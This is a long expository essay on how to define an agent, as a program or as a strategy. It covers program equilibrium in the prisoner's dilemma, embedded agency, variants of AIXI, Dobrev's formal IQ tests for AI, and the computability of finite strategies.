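Each condition is necessary. If a player runs p on x to the end and then cooperates, it implements a strategy for even a single round only if p halts. And if an observation can be any whole number, the player can use that number as n, so the problem that previously required endless play arises in the second round. Even where the method works, it soon becomes impractical as the number of rounds grows. For 100 rounds there are about 10^30 observation sequences, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need some 40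 trillion years.

So the program view can test whether two agents are the same by comparing their programs' texts, which is easy but draws too many distinctions, or by comparing their strategies, which is about right but often impossible. In some games, however, the text itself affects the outcome.

### Players who read each other's programs

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Nigel Howard with introducing such games in 1988. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, developed the theory further. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma that they will play only once. Instead of choosing a move, each submits a program, which can read both programs and then makes the move. Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

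If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player earns 3. If one player submits a different program, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects and the first player earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*. Defection still earns more against any fixed move, but changing programs also changes the opponent's move. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, which always halt.

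This cooperation is fragile, because the original program defects against a copy with an irrelevant comment added (*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, 2016). *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this with programs that cooperate based on a proof about the opponent instead of a matching text. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. No opponent can exploit it if its proof system proves only true statements.

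Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. The argument uses *Löb's theorem*, which says that if a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Let the statement be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". If a proof exists, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so the statement is true. Löb's theorem then implies that a proof does exist, so both copies cooperate. This version of the argument ignores the limit of k characters on the proof search, and a more careful version is needed to account for it.

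Programs can cooperate without proofs by simulating each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates outright and all the others copy it. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 programs long on average. A player who always defects against this program earns only 0.05 · 5 + 0.95 · 1 = 1.2. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) compares the program to tit for tat, which starts a repeated game by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

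### Whether source code is just another observation

The function view can account for all this by treating the opponent's source code as an observation. A program that reads the code and then moves is a function from observations to actions, so it is still a strategy, but in a larger game. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) defines the game this way, with each program inducing a function from the opponent's program to a move, or to probabilities of moves. Tennenholtz himself remarks that a program is a strategy in the game of choosing programs.

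The answer is incomplete, because each player's own code is also visible to the other. Let T be a program that cooperates only with opponents whose text is T. Let T′ be the same program with a comment added, which still compares opponents with the original text T. As functions from the opponent's text to a move, T and T′ are identical. But against an opponent who has submitted T, the player with T earns 3, while the player with T′ cooperates, meets defection and earns 0. The case for the function view rested on the claim that agents with equal strategies earn equal rewards in every environment. Here they don't. (If T′ compared opponents with its own new text instead, it would be a different function, and the example would prove nothing.)

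One can restore the claim by treating the submission of a text as an action. Duclaux and colleagues set the game up this way, with programs as the available moves and payoffs that depend on the pair submitted. T and T′ are then different actions, which explains why they earn different rewards. This keeps the function view, but only by moving programs from the definition of an agent to the set of actions available to it.

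The larger game also cannot admit every function as a player. Suppose each player were a function that takes the opposing player as its input and returns C or D. Cantor's diagonal argument shows that any set of players has more such functions than players. With three players there are eight functions, and adding the missing five as players raises the number of functions to 2^8 = 256. The set of allowed functions therefore has to be restricted when agents respond to one another's identity.

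Players can be restricted to submitting something other than programs. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) reports that Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes let each player submit a formula of arithmetic that refers to the other's formula. Some of these formulas define functions that no program computes, yet the players reach much the same equilibria as they do with programs. Each player needs a finite text for the other to read, but it need not be one a machine can run, so program equilibrium supports the view that an agent is a program less than its name suggests.

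How well the function view's answer works depends on how much the players see. Duclaux and colleagues study *partial transparency*, in which a program receives only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent may have submitted. If that distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits, the players are in effect playing the original game, and only their moves matter. Under full transparency, even a comment in a program's code can matter. Between these extremes, whether the text matters depends on the opponents. Cooper and colleagues note that simulation-based programs treat programs that act the same alike, so a player who meets only such opponents can ignore the text.

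Running time causes a similar problem for the function view, even when no program reads another's code. Fortnow lets players submit arbitrary Turing machines and multiplies each player's payoff by δ^t, where t is the number of steps their program takes and δ is just below 1. Suppose a chess win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1, and δ is 1 − 10^(−12). A program that takes more than about 4.6 trillion steps earns less by winning than by resigning at once. If there is no fast method for perfect play, then perfect play is no longer an equilibrium. Two programs that make identical moves can earn very different payoffs, and the function view can account for this only by counting running time as part of what the agent does.

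### Agents that the environment computes

Russell and Subramanian's architecture runs at a fixed speed whatever the environment does. But real computers can overheat or lose power, and people can reprogram them, because the machine and the agent's computation are part of the world. This is an objection to the program view as well as the function view, since both treat the agent as separate from its environment.

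*Embedded Agency* (2019) presents the objection through two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pixels. He can consider what each possible input would produce. Emmy is part of the world she acts in. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than the world she has to reason about, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it. She can't feed different actions into the world and compare the results, because her action is itself a fact about the world, and only one action will occur.

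Löb's theorem makes this worse for an agent that can reason about its own code. Suppose the agent can take \$5 or \$10 and wants the larger sum. It searches for proofs about what follows from each choice, and takes the \$5 if it finds a proof that if it takes the \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets \$0. If it found such a proof, it would take the \$5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and the second half would be vacuously true because the agent never takes the \$10. A proof would thus make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough takes the \$5 even though it wants the larger sum. The same reasoning lets two copies of DupocBot cooperate.

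An agent's memory can also lie outside its program. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill observe that a cook does not need to remember whether the eggs have been broken if a glance will show it. They add that if the same principles explain organisms and their surroundings, the surface of the body is not an especially important boundary.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring try to define the best agent without a boundary between agent and environment. They start by combining Legg's measure of intelligence with bounded optimality, which gives an agent a fixed number of computation steps per interaction and a fixed number of bits for its code and memory. They then remove the boundary in two stages.

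In the first stage, the environment contains the agent's code and memory and can rewrite them. At each step, the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment determines the policy it actually gets. An outside machine with unlimited power still does the agent's computing. Even so, no agent can do at least as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. The environment identifies the agent by comparing texts, as Tennenholtz's programs do.

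In the second stage, the environment does the computing too. Let π₁ be the agent's initial bits, and let π₂, π₃ and so on be what the environment turns them into. The value of the bits so far is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where the sum runs over all possible next states πₜ. The function ρ gives their probabilities, u is the utility of the sequence, and γₜ is the weight on step t. There are no longer any separate actions or observations. The best agent is the initial text π₁, of at most a given length, with the highest value.

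Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The agent is a square patch of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Patterns that move in from outside can destroy the heart. The best initial patch is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may need to detect and avoid threats. After the first step, the mathematics no longer separates the patch from its surroundings, and it may drift away or merge with them.

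This partly supports the program view, since a designer chooses a finite text. But the text is a small part of the world's initial conditions and no longer runs on a machine that belongs to the agent. Orseau and Ring conclude that any genuine choice lies with the programmers who write the text, who are themselves part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the definition seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

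Wyeth and Hutter make a smaller change to AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts only what the environment will do and treats its own actions as inputs from outside. Their *joint AIXI* predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence, using Solomonoff's mixture of hypotheses, as if one process generated both. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail but had not proved it.

The proven results are mixed. In one simple environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles into predicting this reward with confidence. The total probability it assigns to the rewards so far tends to zero, whereas for ordinary AIXI it stays above a fixed positive number. The failure depends on the fact that the probabilities Solomonoff's mixture assigns to the next symbol can add up to less than 1.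 Rescaling them to add up to 1 makes the predictions correct in the long run in every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. It is not known whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce the sequences that cause the failure.

Wyeth and Hutter have to allow for adversarial actions because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses include neither its own behaviour nor that of a second AIXI. They favour a version of AIXI that avoids this problem by using a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. The agent and its environments are then equally hard to compute. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate this agent with answers that improve over time. But the agent itself still has unlimited computing power, which Russell and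 Subramanian's mail sorter lacked.

### An algorithmic player in an unrestricted world

Legg and Hutter allow any agent and require the environment to be computable. Giorgi Japaridze's *computability logic*, which he introduced in 2003, does the reverse. It treats a computational problem as a game between a machine and its environment. The machine must follow an algorithm, while the environment may behave in any way. The problem is computable if some machine wins no matter what the environment does.

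Suppose the machine plays two games of chess at once, white on one board and black on the other, under rules that exclude draws. It wins overall if it wins on at least one board. A very short program can do this by waiting for the environment's move on one board and copying it to the other. The two boards then show the same game from opposite sides, so the machine wins one of them. This works whether the environment plays like a beginner or follows a perfect strategy that no program could compute.

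Small changes to the rules of a game can separate different kinds of computability. Suppose the environment gives the machine a program and an input, and the machine has to answer "halts" or "never halts". The halting problem is undecidable, so no machine wins every time if it can answer only once. But the problem is limit-computable, so some machine does win every time if it may change its answer.

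Japaridze restricts the theory to games that never penalise a player for thinking too long, so his machine must be an algorithm but need not be fast. This requirement is still too weak by Russell and Subramanian's standard, because a machine can win all of Japaridze's games and miss every deadline in the sorting office.

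## The view that an agent is a finite strategy which programs carry out

Dimiter Dobrev, of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, first defined AI as a program and later as a strategy. He published the first definition in *PC Magazine Bulgaria* in 2000. *A Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (Dobrev, 2004) gives it in one sentence: AI is a program that copes in an arbitrary world no worse than a human. A world has a set of internal states and two functions. One takes the current state and the program's action and gives the next state, and the other gives what the program sees. A life goes well if the program sees many good things and few bad ones.

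Dobrev deliberately left knowledge out of his definition of intelligence, so a newborn baby counts as an intellect. He objected that the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, mixes intelligence with knowledge. He compared this to defining a computer as a box with windows, buttons and some nice games. But his own definition still mentioned humans, and its "arbitrary" worlds excluded those with fatal errors and those too complicated for a human.

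Dobrev's *Formal Definition of AI* (2005) replaced the human with a score and made the world a Turing machine. It took several attempts to exclude trivial programs. If a world is deterministic and restarts for every game, a program can play at random until it wins and then repeat the winning moves forever. Over an endless life, its early losses don't affect its success rate. Dobrev therefore let worlds behave randomly and limited life to 100 games, so that programs which take almost forever to learn would fail. The final version defines AI as a program with an average success above 70% in all worlds that a small Turing machine can generate.

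### From a program to a strategy

Dobrev at first rejected the view that an agent is a strategy. In *Comparison between the two definitions of AI* (2013), he called Legg and Hutter's use of this view "a mistake", because a strategy has no memory. Suppose you decide to fetch a beer from the fridge. Ten seconds later you are on your way there, but your past observations and actions don't show whether you wanted beer or milk.

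This objection fails for a deterministic agent. Its decision followed from its history at the time, and the longer history contains that earlier one, so the same rule can derive the decision again. If the agent privately tossed a coin to choose between beer and milk, the result may be missing from the history. In that case, nothing outside the agent depends on the result yet, and a strategy that chooses between them with equal probability at the fridge behaves the same way. Dobrev also thought it absurd for a device to consult its whole life at every step, which is a good objection to a program but not to a description of what the program does.

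Five years later Dobrev (2018), in *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence*, made AI a strategy and kept the world a program. His reason was that the 2005 definition had two programs playing against each other, which he found "somewhat perplexing". That is more a point about clear exposition than an argument about what agents are. His new definition has two parts:

- An AI strategy is any strategy that scores above 0.7 on a fixed test.
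- An AI program is any program that plays an AI strategy for the first 1,000 games.

Dobrev argues in one line that such a strategy has a program, since it is "computable, because it is finite". Two programs that play identically for 1,000 games carry out the same strategy, even if they play the next game differently. The definition doesn't cover what an AI program does after those 1,000 games, though he hopes it will continue to behave intelligently.

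| | 2005 definition | 2018 definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI | A program | A strategy, or any program that plays it |
| World | Single-tape Turing machine of size 20 or less, partly random | Deterministic multi-tape Turing machine with 1,000 states |
| Life | 100 games | At most 1,000 games |
| Machine steps allowed per move | 800 | 1,000 |
| Machine exceeds that limit | The game is a draw | The move is incorrect |
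| Score | Average over all these worlds | Average over 1,000 chosen worlds |
| Threshold | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The 2018 paper still describes the device as a function that updates an internal state, since a device need not remember everything. It remarks that this description is almost the same as the strategy.

### Worlds, incorrect moves and dead ends

At each step the device sends an action of n symbols and receives m symbols. The first symbol it receives is the reward, which can be nothing, victory, loss, draw or "incorrect move". A victory, loss or draw ends the game, and the next game begins in the same world.

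Dobrev wanted worlds with some structure for the device to discover. An ordinary Turing machine keeps everything on one tape and jumps among its rules, so what it computes can look illogical. His machines have several tapes, which can hold loosely related aspects of the world, and subprograms callable from many places. They also keep the contents of their tapes from one game to the next. Even a deterministic world can therefore respond differently to the same moves in a later game, and a player who repeats the moves of its first winning game may not win again.

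A randomly generated machine will often crash or run for more than 1,000 steps without producing an answer. When this happens, the device's action counts as incorrect, and the examiner restores the machine to its state before the move and asks for another action. In 2005 Dobrev had instead interrupted the machine and left its tape as it was, which he later compared to pulling the plug on a PC.

A life ends early if it reaches a point where every possible action is incorrect, which Dobrev calls a blind alley. He counts all the remaining games as losses, so a player can't protect its score by entering one. Suppose a player has won 300 of its first 500 games and can see that it will lose the other 500. If only completed games counted, it would score 0.6 by entering a blind alley now and 0.3 by playing on. Under Dobrev's rule, it scores 0.3 either way.

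He also penalises stalling. After 1,000 moves without a result, the examiner tells the device that the game is a draw, while the machine carries on undisturbed. If another 1,000 moves pass without a result, the examiner records a loss.

### Global IQ and Local IQ

A strategy's success in a world is its average result per game, with 1 for a victory, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Every game counts equally. Dobrev objects to discounting later games because that gives most weight to the period before the device has learned anything, and we don't judge adults by how they behaved as babies. A player that loses its first 200 games and wins the next 800 has a success of 0.8. If each game counted 1% less than the one before, its success would be about 0.13.

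*Global IQ* is the average success over all the worlds that the test could use:

Global IQ(s) = Σ P(M | interesting) · Success(s, M)

Here s is the strategy, M runs over the machines with 1,000 states, and P is the probability that Dobrev's random procedure selects M, given that its world is "interesting" in a sense explained below. Simpler worlds get more weight because more of the machines produce them, since a simple machine can be padded with unused states. The set of machines is finite, but even with the smallest alphabet that the definition allows, there are more than 10^149,000 ways to fill in a machine's table of rules, so nobody will ever calculate a Global IQ exactly.

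*Local IQ* replaces this sum with an average over 1,000 worlds, M₁ to M₁₀₀₀:

Local IQ(s) = (1/1,000) · [Success(s, M₁) + … + Success(s, M₁₀₀₀)]

The paper's formula for Local IQ omits the division by 1,000, but the text calls Local IQ an average, and without the division almost any strategy would pass 0.7. The random number generator starts from fixed values, so every candidate is tested in the same worlds.

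If the 1,000 worlds were drawn independently and nobody had designed the strategy for them, its Local IQ would usually be within about 0.03 of its Global IQ. But to save effort Dobrev makes each new machine from the previous one by changing a few special states and ten others. He expects this to change the world substantially, since most states are never used. He doesn't test that, and if neighbouring worlds were alike, the estimate would be less precise.

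Most random machines make useless worlds, and perhaps two or three in a thousand make interesting ones. To find these, the examiner lets a random player live one life in each world. The examiner accepts a world only if the player wins at least once, loses at least once, avoids blind alleys, and has at most ten games end because they ran too long.

This filter is meant to remove worlds where the outcome doesn't depend on the player, but it would pass a world that alternates between victory and loss whatever the player does. Every strategy gets 1/2 in such a world. If more than 60% of the test worlds were like this, even a player that won every game in the remaining worlds could not reach 0.7. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, propose a stricter condition for their own tests that would exclude the alternating world. At every point, at least two sequences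 of actions must lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps.

### The crammer

Dobrev acknowledges a weakness in Local IQ. A program written specially for the 1,000 test worlds, which he calls a "crammer", would have a very high Local IQ despite a low Global IQ. It might recognise each world from its first few responses and then play moves that its author had worked out beforehand. In a deterministic world such moves succeed every time, just as anyone who has beaten a deterministic chess program once can beat it again by replaying the game.

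His remedy is to give a suspected crammer another 1,000 worlds, and then more if necessary. This is a sensible way to test candidates, but it isn't part of the definition, which mentions only Local IQ. By that definition, a crammer with a score above 0.7 is AI. The strategy with the highest possible Local IQ would itself be a kind of crammer, since it best suits those particular worlds.

Defining AI by Global IQ would exclude crammers, but then nobody could check exactly whether a strategy qualified. In 2004 Dobrev had suggested an alternative, taking the shortest program that passes. A crammer has to store something about each world, so with enough worlds it becomes longer than a program that learns. But a strategy has no text to measure. Applying this remedy to the 2018 definition would require comparing the programs that implement each strategy, whose details the definition was meant to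 ignore.

### Comparing the score with a human's

Dobrev says that the threshold of 0.7 is arbitrary. He compares it to the pass mark of a company that offers a job to anyone who solves 70% of its test problems and changes the mark if it proves too high or too low. He would change the threshold for AI if it were far from the IQ of a human. Random play would score about 1/2 without the penalties for blind alleys and stalling, and somewhat less with them. He doesn't show that any strategy reaches 0.7. In 2005 he had only assumed that the best program would score about 80%.

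Dobrev also argues that a human is hard to treat as a strategy, which makes it difficult to set the threshold by human performance. He gives four reasons. People don't always act the same way in the same situation. It is unclear how long they should have for each move. Their results depend on how seriously they take the task. And they never start from scratch, since even a newborn has learned something in the womb.

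Random behaviour is the least serious of these problems, since a strategy can assign probabilities to actions, as in Legg and Hutter's framework. Time and effort are harder to deal with. The same person carries out one strategy when hurried or bored and another when given plenty of time and a reward, much as one program carries out different strategies on fast and slow machines. Prior learning matters because the test is meant to measure learning without prior knowledge, which every human already has.

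Dobrev's only human evidence is informal. He reports that his students, given 45 minutes, could not cope with a world that was a coded version of noughts and crosses. He blames the unhelpful coding and the short time, and considers the result unreliable. So the 0.7 has no measured connection to human intelligence, and establishing one with his test would not be easy.

### The C-test and the observer

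The 2018 paper also criticises an earlier formal test, the *C-test*, which José Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s. The C stands for comprehension. The test consists of letter series to continue, ordered by difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give these examples:

| Complexity | Series | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j, … | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, … | d |

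The numbers measure *Kt*, a version of Kolmogorov complexity (K). The Kt of a series is the smallest sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time, among all programs that print the series. Unlike K, Kt is computable.

Dobrev objects that this defines an "observer" rather than an agent. An observer's output can affect its reward but not the world. Someone who trades shares with a virtual wallet, for example, can make or lose imaginary money without moving any prices. AI has to understand the world and plan its actions, and an observer does only the first. It also can't experiment, which Dobrev thinks seriously limits what it can learn.

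Dobrev also complains that the C-test is "all or nothing", because each series has a single pattern that the subject either finds or misses. For example, the series of complexity 12 interleaves a, z, y, x with a, c, e, g. A person who notices only the rising letters answers "g" and gets full marks, while one who notices only the falling letters gets nothing. Dobrev would have the subject predict every symbol and spread bets over several possibilities, so that both people would get credit for half the pattern. He would also generate the series from random programs instead of selecting ones without exceptions.

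If two patterns of similar complexity fit a series, the choice of universal machine can decide which is simpler, so marking one of them wrong is arbitrary. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain that the C-test therefore uses only series whose shortest pattern fits every symbol and has no rival of similar complexity. This restriction reduces the arbitrariness without removing it. The test as a whole is also more graded than its single items, because a subject can solve the easy series and fail the hard ones. People's scores on the test correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test.

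The argument for testing observers is that finding patterns also takes memory, to store and match observations, and deduction, to check a pattern against them. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted Dobrev's main point eight years before he made it. They say that active environments also require planning, which a C-test does not, and that the C-test perhaps covers only part of intelligence. They were persuaded partly because fairly simple specialised programs could do reasonably well on some human IQ tests, which is close to the problem of the crammer. The C-test's designer had proposed an interactive version from the start, in which the subject would get the correct answer, and perhaps a reward or penalty, after each guess.

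### Thinking time

The examiner can calculate Local IQ exactly, which is a practical advantage over Υ, Legg and Hutter's score. A candidate plays at most 1,000 games of about 1,000 moves in each of 1,000 worlds, or roughly a billion moves in total. Dobrev estimates that the examiner's calculations would take minutes. Like Υ, Local IQ does not require any particular internal design of the candidate. Because each life ends, it also needs no discount rate.

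The minutes do not include the candidate's thinking time. At one second a move, a billion moves take over 30 years. Dobrev says that the question of time doesn't arise for a strategy, but that a tester must announce a time limit for a program. He doesn't set one, so his definition of an AI program includes programs that would pass only after an extremely long wait.

Dobrev had described such a program in 2005. It works out the average success of every possible strategy for 100 games and plays the best one. He remarks that it is easy to write but would not make its first move before the end of the universe, and that it isn't the program anyone is looking for. He objected to the program's speed but not to its strategy. When he defined AI as a strategy in 2018, he removed speed from the definition, although speed is what separates this program from a useful one. Russell and Subramanian's framework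 counts every second of thinking, but it makes the best program depend on a particular machine, a dependence that Dobrev's definition avoids.

### Reception

This is one author's research programme, and discussion of it by other researchers is hard to find. The journal version, Dobrev (2019), *The IQ of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in the Serdica Journal of Computing, which belongs to his own institute. The 2018 paper reports no test results. Dobrev had no candidate programs to test, and he suggested that a student might write the code for the test as a course project.

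In 2013 Dobrev believed that Legg and Hutter had taken up his definitions without citing them, and he welcomed their papers as the first recognition of his work. *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition* (Dobrev 2022) withdraws the accusation and apologises. He thereby gave up the only recognition by other researchers that he had claimed for his definitions. He had since read Hutter's 2000 paper carefully and found the main concepts there, and he now credits Hernández-Orallo with the first definition and Hutter with substantially improving it. Dobrev's 2022 definition has no fixed lifespan, so it also drops the 1,000-game strategy.

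## Is every finite strategy computable?

Dobrev's one-line argument, that an AI strategy has a program because it is finite, depends on what "finite" means. In the journal version of his 2022 paper, published in 2025, Dobrev generalizes this to "all finite functions are computable". This is true if a finite function is one with finitely many inputs and outputs. But people also call a strategy finite because a finite text describes it, or because a machine with a fixed amount of memory can carry it out. A strategy with a finite description may have no program, while one that needs only a fixed amount of memory always has one. Many computable strategies, however, need more memory than any fixed amount.

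### A table of every history

A deterministic strategy is computable if it has a horizon of n steps and its actions and observations come from finite alphabets. Such a strategy has to choose an action on only finitely many histories, so a program can store them all in a table with the strategy's action for each. When the program receives a history, it finds that history in the table and prints the action listed there. The search always ends because the table is finite. On longer histories the program can print anything, because the strategy has no action there.

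For three rounds with actions C and D, a strategy can be written as seven letters, one for each observation sequence. If the sequences are ordered empty, c, d, cc, cd, dc, dd, then tit for tat is CCDCDCD. There are 128 such strings, each a different strategy. A program can store any of them and look up the action for each observation sequence, so every one of these strategies is computable, even if its letters were chosen by tossing coins.

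With two possible observations and a million steps, roughly the length of a life in Dobrev's test, the table has 2^1,000,000 − 1 entries, or about 10^301,030. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the observable universe can hold at most 10^120 bits. At one bit per action, the largest table that would fit covers 398 steps.

A strategy that follows a simple rule, such as tit for tat, has a program far shorter than its table. Few strategies do, for the same reason that few strings can be compressed. Fewer than one strategy in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than a bare list of its actions. Almost all strategies with a horizon of a million steps can be computed only by programs too long to exist in our universe.

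The proof also works only if both alphabets are finite. If an observation can be any whole number, a strategy with a horizon of two steps can cooperate at first and then, after observing n, cooperate exactly when Turing machine number n halts. Its table would be infinitely long, and a program for it would solve the halting problem. Michael Rabin's game, in which one player has a winning strategy but no computable one, also depends on moves that can be any whole number.

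The proof also does not cover every strategy that randomises. For example, a one-step strategy could cooperate with probability p, where the nth binary digit of p is 1 if machine n halts and 0 otherwise. Its table has only one row, but no program can compute p, so the strategy is not computable by the usual definition for randomising agents.

In practice, this exception hardly matters, because rational numbers can approximate any probability as closely as we like. With two actions, rounding each probability to 40 binary digits changes it by less than 10^(−12). Over a million steps, this alters the probability of any set of histories by less than 10^(−6), so a score between 0 and 1 also changes by less than 10^(−6). The rounded strategy has a finite table of rational numbers, and a program with access to fair coin tosses can carry it out exactly.

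### When nobody can find the program

The table proof shows that a program exists, but doesn't always provide a way to find it. Suppose we number all Turing machines, start each on a blank tape, and want a table of which of the first 1,000 halt. There are 2^1,000 possible tables, and for each one there is a program that prints it. One of these tables is right, so some program prints the right table.

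There is even a short program that prints the table. If we knew that exactly 612 of the machines halt, we could run all 1,000 side by side until 612 had stopped, and conclude that the others never will. The number that halt is between 0 and 1,000, so one of 1,001 short programs, each with a different number built in, prints the right table. But we can't identify it by running them all, because programs with too low a number stop early and mark some machines wrongly, and those with too high a number run forever.

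Mathematicians may be unable to work out whether each machine in a long list halts, because a long enough list includes a machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and halts only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, this machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, mathematicians can't prove that from these axioms. They can still use the axioms to prove that some program prints the right table, but they can't prove it of any particular program.

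A strategy can have this problem even if it never looks at its history. One example is the strategy that always cooperates if Goldbach's conjecture is true and always defects if it is false. The conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The strategy is computable because it is one of two constant strategies, each of which has a one-line program. While the conjecture remains open, nobody knows which program is right. The problem does not depend on the horizon, since the strategy covers endless play.

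Dobrev calls the best policy in his later definition "uncomputable and therefore non-constructive", meaning that it exists but nobody can display it. The Goldbach strategy shows that a strategy can be computable even when nobody can identify a program that computes it.

### One program for each horizon, but none for all

The same gap matters more when the horizon varies. The *halting-based strategy* cooperates at step n exactly when machine n halts, whatever the other player does. If we cut it off at any fixed horizon, it is computable because a finite table can list its moves. Over endless play it is not computable, because a program for it would solve the halting problem.

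So no single algorithm can take any horizon and return a program for the strategy up to that horizon, even though such a program exists for every horizon. If such an algorithm existed, we could find out whether machine n halts by giving it horizon n and running the resulting program to step n.

These programs can be short. For a horizon of a million steps, a program needs only the horizon and the number of machines that halt, each of which takes about 20 bits, plus a fixed procedure for running the machines side by side. But it is hopelessly slow, because it has to wait for the slowest machine that halts. No computable function of the horizon limits this waiting time, since we could use such a limit to decide when to give up on a machine, which would again solve the halting problem. With a typical random table, looking up an entry is fast, but no computer could store the table.

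Dargaj and Simonsen use a closely related family of sets for which one algorithm does work. The set for n contains each number i, up to n, for which machine i outputs 0 within n − i steps when given its own number as input. Every such set is finite, so some program decides membership in it. They point out that a single Turing machine can also take n and output that program, because it only has to simulate the machines for a limited number of steps. Without the time limit, each set would still be finite and have its own program, but no machine could output the right program for every n.

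### Two readings of "there is a program"

Classical mathematicians accept the argument about Goldbach's conjecture as a proof that a program exists, because the conjecture is either true or false and there is a program in both cases. Constructive mathematicians, who belong to a minority tradition that goes back to L. E. J. Brouwer in the early twentieth century, say that something exists only if they can produce it or have a method for producing it. They also assert "A or B" only if they can establish one of the two. They would grant only that supposing neither program is right for the Goldbach strategy leads to a contradiction.

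But constructive mathematicians accept the lookup table. For them, defining a function means giving a method for finding its value on each input. Anyone with such a method can apply it to each of the finitely many histories, fill in the table and write the program. They would object instead to the claim that the description defines a strategy while the conjecture is open. Both schools can therefore agree that every deterministic strategy with a finite horizon and finite alphabets is computable, though they disagree about when someone has specified one.

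### Finite descriptions

The halting-based strategy has a finite description, which we can write as one sentence in the language of arithmetic: cooperate at step n if and only if there is a number t such that machine n halts within t steps. A program can check any given t by running the machine, but it can't check all of the infinitely many values of t. So a finite text can define exactly one strategy without providing a way to carry it out. The definition of Hutter's AIXI also fits on one line, but no program implements it.

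Even a program may fail to describe a strategy, because it may run forever without making a move. Suppose a player takes the number of the current round and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The player then cooperates if this took an even number of steps and defects otherwise. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. Unless somebody proves it, we don't know whether this program makes a move in every round, as a strategy for endless play must. No algorithm can decide this for every program, since such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

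Restricting the programming language avoids this uncertainty. Hibbard describes a language with fixed-size arrays, no recursive functions, and only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they begin. Every program in it halts. But any language in which every program halts, and whose texts an algorithm can recognise and run, omits some computable strategy. The diagonal argument constructs one such strategy, which at step n runs the language's nth deterministic program on the history so far and does the opposite. This always finishes because every program in the language halts, whereas the same construction over all programs may not finish.

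The Church–Turing thesis doesn't imply that the halting-based strategy has a program either. It covers only *effective methods*, which are exact instructions that a person could in principle follow with pencil and paper, without insight or luck. The thesis doesn't apply to a definition in arithmetic that states which action is correct without giving a method for finding it.

Dobrev reads the thesis more broadly, as the claim that a computer program can emulate any information system, and concludes that AI is a program. This broader reading is a claim about what physical systems can do. It may well be true, but the thesis about pencil-and-paper methods does not imply it.

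A fixed horizon makes both versions unnecessary. Suppose a brain, or a machine with a halting oracle, received one of two observations at each of a million steps and responded deterministically. Its responses to every possible sequence of observations would fit in a finite table, and some program would reproduce them all. An observer's record of such a machine could differ from that of every program only if the interaction never ended.

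### Finite memory

A *finite-state strategy* is one that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can carry out. Each state has an action, and the current state and the latest observation together determine the next state. Tit for tat needs two states:

| State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
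| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

If we change one entry, so that the machine stays in state 2 when the other player cooperates, we get GRIM, which defects forever once the other player has defected. Both machines play forever and respond to infinitely many histories, although each fits in four short lines.

Every finite-state strategy is computable, since a program can store its table and follow it through the history from the start. A deterministic strategy with a finite horizon and finite alphabets is also finite-state if we let it play C after the horizon. A machine can use one state for each observation sequence, plus one for everything after the horizon. With two observations and n steps, this takes 2^n states.

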